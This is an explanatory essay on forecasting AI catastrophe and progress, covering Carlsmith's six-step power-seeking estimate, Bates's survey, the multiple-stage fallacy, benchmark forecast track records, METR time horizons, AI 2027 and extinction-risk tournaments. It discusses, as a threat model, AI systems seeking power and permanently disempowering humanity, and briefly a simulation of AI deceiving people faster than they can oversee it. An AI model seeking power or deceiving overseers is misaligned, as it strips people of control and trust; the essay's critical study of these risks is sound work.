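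The closest experiments are in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, in which graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions. Probabilities calculated from conditional parts were more accurate than direct estimates, and more consistent when the students answered again.

Suppose there is a 30% chance of a storm tomorrow, an 80% chance that your flight will be late if there is a storm, and a 10% chance that it will be late if there isn't. The chance of a late flight is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31%. Multiplying only the first two numbers gives 24%, the chance of both a storm and a late flight. The best-known calculation of the risk from AI also multiplies the probabilities along only one path.

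### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. It covers systems that would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and that would make plans and understand how gaining power over people would help those plans.

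The catastrophe here is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes human extinction and outcomes in which people survive without any control over their future.

Each step's probability is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened. The last two columns show a group of superforecasters' answers from May 2023, as reported in Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

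| Step, by 2070 | 2021 report | Product so far | Super­forecasters | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Some of them seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
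| 5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%, without giving new numbers for the steps. Small increases in the first five probabilities, to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, would bring the product to 10%. In the original report, Carlsmith tried low and high values for every step and got overall estimates from about 1% to about 40%.

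### From 18.7% to 1.6% with the same answers

Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) uses similar steps but gets a much lower headline figure, mainly by summarizing the numbers differently. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. The questions assumed that someone will invent human-level AI and set no deadline, so the results aren't directly comparable with the 5%. (Dividing that figure by the 65% for the first step gives about 8%, still with a deadline of 2070.)

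Multiplying the respondents' average answers gives 18.7%. Bates instead picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were above 50%. The headline figure of 1.6% is their geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the odds rather than the probabilities themselves.

A smaller example shows why the choice of summary matters so much. Suppose a disaster requires two steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the other's. This gives four equally likely cases.

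| First step | Second step | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

The mean is 25%, the median is 9%, and the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to 13%. If there were 400 planets, with 100 in each row, we should expect 1 + 9 + 9 + 81 = 100 disasters, or 25%. An insurer who used the median and charged each planet $9 for $100 of cover would collect $3,600 and pay out $10,000. The mean is the right answer if the question is how likely a disaster is, even though three-quarters of the planets face a risk of 9% or less.

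The same applies to the simulations if we treat each one as a way the world might be. Bates puts their simple average at perhaps 15%. In theory it should be close to 18.7%, because when draws are independent, the average of their products equals the product of their averages. So on this reading, 1.6% is not the probability of catastrophe.

Bates cares more about the spread than about any single figure. He argues that funders should find out whether the risk is high or low before choosing a strategy, which is sensible, because an insurer who could learn which row a planet was in would charge some planets $1 and others $81.

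A better defence of the geometric mean is that the survey answers are opinions about one world, not a list of possible worlds. Forecasters often combine opinions by averaging the logarithms of the odds. But the simulation doesn't average the respondents' own forecasts. It creates imaginary forecasters by mixing answers from different respondents, so one may combine an optimist's answer to step 3 with a pessimist's answer to step 5. If people who give high answers to one step also give high answers to others, this mixing produces too many middling products and too few very low or very high ones. In the two-step example, suppose both steps always get the same answer, either 10% or 90%. The only possible risks are then 1% and 81%, and the mean rises from 25% to 41%. Bates acknowledges that the method breaks down when steps are correlated.

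### Do long chains make everything look unlikely?

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 2% overall. Trump passed the first four, and prediction markets then gave him a 74% chance of passing the last two, while Silver's numbers implied 25%. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this case to argue that people should avoid the method altogether, and he describes three errors.

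One mistake is to estimate later steps without fully assuming that the earlier ones happened. Suppose a candidate must pass six stages and has a 20% chance of being much stronger than anyone realizes. A strong candidate passes each stage 90% of the time and a weak one 30% of the time. The chance of passing any single stage, estimated separately, is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 42%, and multiplying six of these gives 0.5%. But the chance of passing all six is 0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.3⁶ = 11%, because a candidate who passes the early stages is probably strong.

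After passing four stages, this candidate has a 78% chance of passing the last two, close to the markets' figure for Trump. A low early forecast is therefore compatible with a high later one. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of the argument, concedes that Silver's low initial forecast might not have been wrong. One surprising nomination can't show that the method usually underestimates probabilities, especially when critics chose the example after the surprise.

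Carlsmith estimates the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones are true. For example, he gives step 4 65% partly because, if steps 2 and 3 are true, companies will be tempted to use unsafe systems. But it is hard to imagine how much we would have learned by the time four alarming things had happened, and Carlsmith accepts that he may not have adjusted his estimates enough.

Both sets of forecasts show hints of this problem. The superforecasters' answers multiply to 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%. Bates's respondents gave an average of 23.2% when asked directly, compared with 18.7% from the steps.

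The superforecasters' gap could be partly an artefact of using medians. Suppose three people estimate the probabilities of two steps as 80% and 10%, 10% and 80%, and 10% and 10%. The median for each step is 10%, so the medians multiply to 1%, but if each person multiplies their own two estimates, the median result is 8%. A gap also doesn't show that the direct answer is better, because the conjunction fallacy may lead people to give too high a probability to a vivid story when they judge it as a whole.

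The second error Yudkowsky describes is leaving out other routes to the outcome, just as a flight can be late without a storm. Carlsmith calls the 5% a lower bound for this reason. Developers might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, for instance, without the strong incentives in step 2. Carlsmith would add one or two percentage points for such cases. The calculation also leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse AI that does what they want.

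*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that adding routes creates the opposite risk, an estimate that is too high. If ten separate routes each have a 1% chance, the total is about 10%. Someone who gives each route 5%, which seems just as modest, will get a total of 40% to 50%.

The third error comes from people's reluctance to give probabilities near 0% or 100%. Someone who never goes above 80% for any step can't get more than 26% from six steps or 7% from twelve. A sceptic can therefore make almost anything look unlikely by listing more steps.

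Carlsmith tried to check for this by compressing the argument into three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%, but the check is weak because the same person chose the numbers after getting used to the six-step version. Giving the shorter list to a random half of the superforecasters or of Bates's respondents would have been a better test.

Forecasters can also go wrong by not splitting the question. In a discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replies that a single overall estimate can hide how many things have to happen. Jeff Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, also defends the method while agreeing that people can misuse it. Yudkowsky had singled out Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, will work. These replies persuasively defend careful use of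 the method, since forecasters can try to correct all three errors. But nobody has shown how well forecasters correct these errors for events like this.

### A calculation made of judgments

The main benefit of the six steps is that they show where people disagree, which is hard to discover from final estimates such as 5% and 1% alone. Through step 3, the superforecasters' cumulative probability was 42%, twice the 2021 report's 21%. Most of the later gap comes from step 5, where they gave a 5% chance that the damage would grow into a permanent loss of human control, and the report gave 40%. Step 6 is partly a question of values, as Carlsmith notes, so a forecasting record is little guide to the right answer.

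The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project is building a more detailed model of how advanced AI could lead to disaster. The model also follows a chain of conditional steps, but more technical models can supply some of the inputs, such as when powerful systems will arrive. Bates offers the survey's numbers only as a stopgap until the project produces better ones. The modellers would still have to rely on expert judgment for some inputs, because we have no record of past cases from which to estimate how governments would respond to an AI system trying to gain power.

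None of these quantitative models has been confirmed. Some of the formulas that beat psychologists and parole boards also used human judgments as inputs, but researchers had compared their predictions with thousands of known outcomes. Nobody has done this for the steps to an AI catastrophe, so the success of those formulas is no reason to trust the 5%, the 1.6% or the 0.2%. Each figure is about as credible as the judgments that went into it, and Carlsmith warns that the 2021 judgments came from someone whose friends and colleagues were unusually worried about AI.

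The conditions under which splitting helped in the experiments may not hold here either. The parts of the wheat question were easier to estimate than the world harvest itself, but it isn't clear that anyone can estimate step 5 better than the chance of the whole catastrophe. Errors in the steps are also likely to go in the same direction. A person who overestimates how capable AI will become may overestimate the incentives to use it, the damage it will do and the difficulty of stopping it.

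Waiting until 2070 won't do much to show whether 5% or 0.2% was the better forecast, because under both the most likely outcome is no catastrophe. Some of the steps can be checked sooner, especially the first, which is a forecast of AI progress.

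## Forecasts of AI progress and how they turned out

Forecasters have been making numerical predictions about AI for years, and enough time has passed to check some of them. Most of those checked concern test scores, company revenue and other things anyone can look up.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which asked 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and related subjects. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They forecast and debated in four stages, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither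 group changed the other's views much.

By 2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The table, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probabilities the two groups gave to four AI results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
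| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these are the probabilities of results at least as good as the real ones, a calibrated forecaster's should average about 50%, not 100%, because high results would surprise such a forecaster as often as low ones. If the four results were independent, a calibrated forecaster would average 9.7% or less about 0.1% of the time, and 24.6% or less about 4% of the time. But the same advances in language models probably raised all four results, so bad luck is a more plausible explanation than these figures suggest.

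The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but perhaps only because the experts expected faster progress in general. On the climate questions, the same optimism made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

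Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a forecast of "no change" or a rule that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat "no change", but none that it beat the trend rule.

The Institute's summary gives the trend rule's score only for all the questions combined, so it doesn't show whether the rule also did better on AI. The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. AI test scores changed quickly, and it isn't obvious which trend a rule should have continued. In mid-2022, Google's Minerva model raised the record on MATH from about 7% to 50%. A straight line fitted to the earlier scores would have given a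 forecast that was far too low, and one drawn through the jump would soon have passed 100%.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

People who forecast only a year ahead did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts from a survey of 421 people, most with some experience in AI. The starting scores below include those of OpenAI's o3 model where it had set a record.

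| Measure | Start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
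| Americans who call technology the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

Of the respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts, several argued from how hard the tasks looked rather than extrapolating earlier scores, or argued that companies would avoid reporting strong hacking abilities. Both arguments pointed to scores that were too low. On SWE-Bench, respondents argued that companies were training their models specifically for the test, which was plausible but led to forecasts that were too high.

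Extrapolation led to revenue forecasts that were too low. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple each year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Epoch AI calculates that even tripling an up-to-date starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

Half of these forecasters expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their forecasts for 2025 were no more accurate than those of the forecasters who expected such machines later.

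Forecasts for 2026 were mostly too low. Todd (2026) scores 18 months of these forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd belongs to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, superforecasters and the public. In August 2025, Todd predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. For LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

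Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion, which may prove too high.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He chose which forecasts to score, and some were his own, so this ranking is less reliable than a preregistered comparison. But a forecast of 32% was far too low when the actual score was 94%, regardless of which other forecasts he chose.

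AI seems to have advanced faster in mathematics than most forecasters expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, but formal validation could take several years. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027, partly on the argument that solving hard problems with known answers is very different from having new insights.

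Todd also attributes the low forecasts to uncertainty about the trend. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether AI would keep following the faster trend that began in 2024 or return to the earlier one, so Todd often chose a number halfway between. Those numbers were too low because the faster trend continued.

The other mistake was to extrapolate in percentage points rather than odds. Suppose a model solves 2% of the problems on a test, and the odds of its solving a typical problem double every three months. Its score will be about 4% after three months, 25% after a year and 84% after two years. Someone who saw the same rise from 2% to 4% but added two points every three months would predict only 18% after two years.

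### When will AI match people?

Forecasting next year's test scores is easier than forecasting when AI will be able to do most human work, and only the test-score forecasts have a track record. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a panel's spring 2026 forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The panel defined AGI as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of their tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

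The condition matters. An 80% chance of AGI this century and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes at all make a 40% chance by 2050. The experts gave 2065 as the year by which AGI is 75% likely on the same condition, so their overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because it combines the medians of separate answers.)

Answers to such questions also depend heavily on the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

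Timeline models are meant to replace these overall impressions with a calculation. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, produced the best-known early one in 2020. She used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. The model then projected how fast chips would get cheaper, training budgets would grow, and better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. The forecast is the year in which some developer can afford the training run. Cotra's median was about 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040.

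Researchers can measure chip prices, budgets and algorithmic progress, but they have to assume how much computation human-level AI would need. Nobody has trained such a system, and the brain may be a poor guide to what a computer requires.

Even for the measurable inputs, different estimates can lead to very different dates. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares Epoch AI's inputs for a later compute-based model with the 2022 tournament participants' forecasts.

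| Yearly growth | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Gains from better algorithms, in powers of ten | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.23 |

Suppose developers need ten million times as much effective computation as they have now, and chips become ten times cheaper per decade. The midpoints of Epoch AI's input ranges imply that developers will get there in about 10 years, and the midpoints of the superforecasters' ranges imply about 25. Even a perfect model would therefore have given a late date if it had used inputs from the superforecasters, who gave the AI results of 2025 a 9.7% chance.

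Nobody can score Cotra's date yet. A discussion of the work on the blog Astral Codex Ten is headlined "Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project." One reader there used to think such timelines were biased too short because people want to live to see AGI, but now thinks they were biased too long. Cotra has a good record on short-term forecasts, having come third among the 421 people who made forecasts for 2025.

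### METR's task-length trend

Later timeline models rely less on comparisons with the human brain and more on what AI systems can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives them software tasks and estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. A system that solves almost all the ten-minute tasks, half of the two-hour tasks and hardly any two-day tasks has a 50% time horizon of two hours. Its 80% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is shorter.

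METR had estimated that horizons double every seven months, or roughly triple every year. After METR added longer tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* (2026) estimated from the data that horizons had recently been growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. It also used a causal argument to predict that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already spending much of their computing budget on reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

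In its spring 2026 survey, the panel predicted the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record on April 20 was 1.5 hours. If the 80% horizon grows at the rates above, it will reach 3.4 hours by the end of December if it doubles every seven months, or 7.5 hours if it grows tenfold a year. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Whatever their reasoning, they were in effect forecasting a return to the old trend of doubling every seven months. Before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd had predicted 6 hours by the end of the year, which still looked about right in October.

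The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

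Equal proportional increases in the time horizon may not mean equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

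METR is also running out of hard tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities had become harder to measure. If the strongest models solve nearly everything, METR can't distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 100.

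### AI 2027 and its critics

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about three years. One of the models behind it extended METR's trend to estimate when AI could replace the best programmers. The estimate depends on how long a horizon such an AI needs and whether the doubling time stays constant, and METR's data don't establish either. The table shows how many months it would take to go from a horizon of 3 hours to one of 167 hours (a month of work) or 2,000 hours (a year).

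| How the horizon grows | To a month of work | To a year of work |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months | 41 | 66 |
| First doubling takes 7 months, each later one 10% less time | 32 | 44 |
| Doubles every 3.6 months | 21 | 34 |
| First doubling takes 3.6 months, each later one 10% less time | 16 | 23 |

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected especially to the assumption that doublings speed up in this way. If the first doubling takes 7 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take only 7 / 0.1 = 70 months, however many there are. The horizon becomes infinite after 70 months whether it starts at three hours or three seconds, so the assumed speed-up largely determines the answer.

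Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, checked the critique for errors and agreed with parts of it. Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes but maintained that AI might well surpass the best programmers by 2027. Lifland had already released an updated model, but titotal thought most of the objections applied to that one too.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, estimate that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the pace it predicted. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The 80% time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that AI can complete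 80% of the time, grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the team's model in which superhuman programmers arrive in March 2027. But it grew only 0.66 times as fast as the curve in the original graph, which the team had drawn incorrectly.

The typical run's match with the early data is weak evidence for its later forecasts, because an accelerating curve can fit early data well and still be far off a year later. The same run has the 80% horizon reaching 120 hours, or about three working weeks, by the end of 2026. If Todd's figure of 6 hours is about right, that forecast will be 20 times the true figure. However, METR has few long tasks, which may make the measured horizon too low.

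In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's. It also conceded that nobody knows what horizon would be enough and that people disagree about how much the horizon trend will accelerate. The model's builders now prefer to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and they assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every 5 months, and that AI could replace a company's programmers once uplift reached 20. On these estimates, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

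Nobody has measured these inputs well. In an Anthropic survey, employees put uplift at 4 on average, and the Project estimates from such surveys that uplift minus one doubles every 3.5 months. These figures shorten the wait to 9 months. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR experiment, as roughly the lowest plausible uplift. Starting from 1.04 with the 5-month doubling time lengthens the wait to 44 months. Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolating uplift, revenue and time horizons gave nearly the same date. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they admit in the update that they may have subconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed their views.

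The original model's median date for a superhuman programmer was December 2028, but Lifland had also used his judgment to move it to 2030, to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. In mid-2026 he thought the later date looked more accurate. That assessment was premature, because in November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI will probably be able to replace a company's human AI researchers at some point in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down.

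They changed their minds because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, and had guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On these figures, AI's effect on the speed of research was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, so the new date depends on another uncertain judgment.

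Forecasters outside the Project had argued for later dates from the start. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, expected superhuman programmers to take longer because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. The Project moved towards this view during 2025 and away from it again in early 2026. Looking back after a year, FutureSearch found many of the specific predictions in *AI 2027* close to reality.

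None of these timeline models has been confirmed. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field lacks forecasts with known outcomes and independent checks of its most influential models. The AI Futures Project has replaced or revised its model several times since 2025, so a good grade for an old version is weak evidence that the current one is accurate.

### Extrapolation against argument from principle

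No study directly compares the accuracy of people who extrapolated AI trends with that of people who argued from principle. Surveys have compared experts with superforecasters, and people who expect AGI soon with people who don't, but each of these groups contains both kinds of forecaster.

The limited evidence favours extrapolating trends when forecasting test scores a year or two ahead. Arguments that a test was too hard, or that AI would lack new insights, led people to expect too little progress on Cybench and in mathematics. Arguments for unusually fast progress were also wrong, as on SWE-Bench. But it was clear only in hindsight that the faster trend would continue. A forecaster who carefully extrapolated from the seven-month doubling time would have predicted too little progress, and one who predicted that AI companies' revenue would triple would have been even further off.

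Argument from principle did best in predicting that AI would start to speed up AI research, which no straight trend line includes. METR's estimate suggests that this is happening, and sooner than *AI 2027* predicted. Todd ranks the leaders of AI companies as the most accurate, but they don't clearly belong with either the quantitative or the verbal forecasters. They could see unreleased AI models, which probably helped them more than any forecasting method.

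Judgment may improve on simple rules even in forecasting AI. The forecasting platform Metaculus analysed its own AI questions and found that its crowd's forecasts clearly beat naive baselines. The analysis doesn't show how individual forecasters reached their numbers.

The Forecasting Research Institute could run the missing test on its panel. It could show a random half of the panel a benchmark's past scores with two fitted curves, one for the long-term trend and one for the recent trend, and show the other half only the scores. With enough benchmarks, it would have results within a year or two.

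## How much weight to give claims of AI catastrophe that lack a confirmed model

Researchers can soon check a forecast of next year's benchmark scores, but nobody would be alive to score a correct forecast that AI will wipe out humanity by 2100. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks people who predict extinction should at least produce a model. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* (2023) quotes his remarks on the podcast EconTalk. Cowen had asked many well-informed people for a mathematical model of how AI would end the world, and concluded that nobody had made one in about 20 years of serious discussion. People who worry about COVID-19 or climate change, by contrast, can point to many models, which researchers test against data.

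Building a model of AI catastrophe is easier than confirming one, and the case for catastrophe lacks a confirmed model. One person who took up the challenge built a simulation in which AI systems at first become better aligned with what people want, then rapidly less aligned once they can deceive people faster than people can oversee them. Cowen agreed with its builder that it was "cool, but not actual evidence". Carlsmith's six-step calculation is also an explicit model, but nobody has been able to check it.

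The lack of a confirmed model removes one possible reason to believe a claim of AI catastrophe, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. Whether or not a catastrophe is coming, nobody could have checked a model of it against outcomes by now.

### No reference class, theory or track record

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in more detail for ignoring the numbers. Insurers can justify a driver's estimated risk by pointing to accidents among similar drivers. For human extinction from AI, people have proposed reference classes such as animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't use any of these to predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

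A good theory can make up for a missing reference class. No asteroid has destroyed a civilization, but researchers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop and how governments will respond.

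Forecasters could instead ask to be trusted because of their records, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record can't show whether someone exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast, with these probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 100%. One always reports the true probability. The other does too, except that he never goes below 1%, so he gives a one-in-a-million risk a 1% chance. Under the Brier score, each would have to make about a trillion forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of getting the better score. Under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, each would need about a hundred million.

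The trillion comes from comparing Gus's error with the effect of luck. Gus is wrong only about the 1% of events whose true probability is below 1%, and on those his expected Brier score is worse by at most 0.01², or 0.0001. Averaged over all events, the gap is at most 0.01³, or one in a million. Luck moves an average score over N forecasts by about √(0.1/N), which is smaller than that gap only when N is in the hundreds of billions or more.

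But most of the noise in this example comes from Fay and Gus answering different questions. If they answered the same ones, they would get identical scores on 99% of them, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under either scoring rule. If all the questions were about events with probabilities below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. So a tournament could catch someone like Gus, but catching a forecaster who never goes below 0.01% would take about 100,000 questions on events rarer than that.

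The objection about reference classes is harder to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that we would have no reason to believe a forecaster who predicted that aliens will land within a year, even if that forecaster had an excellent record on elections.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a high number. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their numbers. That is a reasonable rule for politics, but getting the most accurate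 estimate requires looking for errors in both directions.

### Estimates that discussion barely moved

These estimates were far apart in the 2022 tournament. Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the median answers below. Extinction here includes a fall in the human population to below 5,000.

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
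| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

People also disagreed within each group. A quarter of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' explanations and found hardly any quantitative models, especially for what would happen once powerful AI existed. The forecasts are judgments supported by verbal argument, including speculation that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

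Different views about how soon AI will become powerful explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%, which reduced the ratio between them from about nine to six.

A question's wording can matter even more. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 912 college graduates. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median 2% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, they completed the phrase "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Their median answer was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. Experts may be less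 easily swayed by wording, but we shouldn't assume they are immune.

The tournament's two groups moved little closer to agreement after months of argument. Karger and colleagues find this puzzling if the participants were carefully updating on evidence, but less puzzling if they were looking for support for their existing beliefs. The people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, when a wrong forecast could soon embarrass them. They also overestimated how worried others were.

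The Institute tried again in 2023 with people chosen because they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for the source of their dispute. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the typical concerned participant 31. They forecast the chance that by 2100 AI would cause extinction or a collapse from which humanity wouldn't recover for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because the public and policymakers had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, rather than because of the debate.

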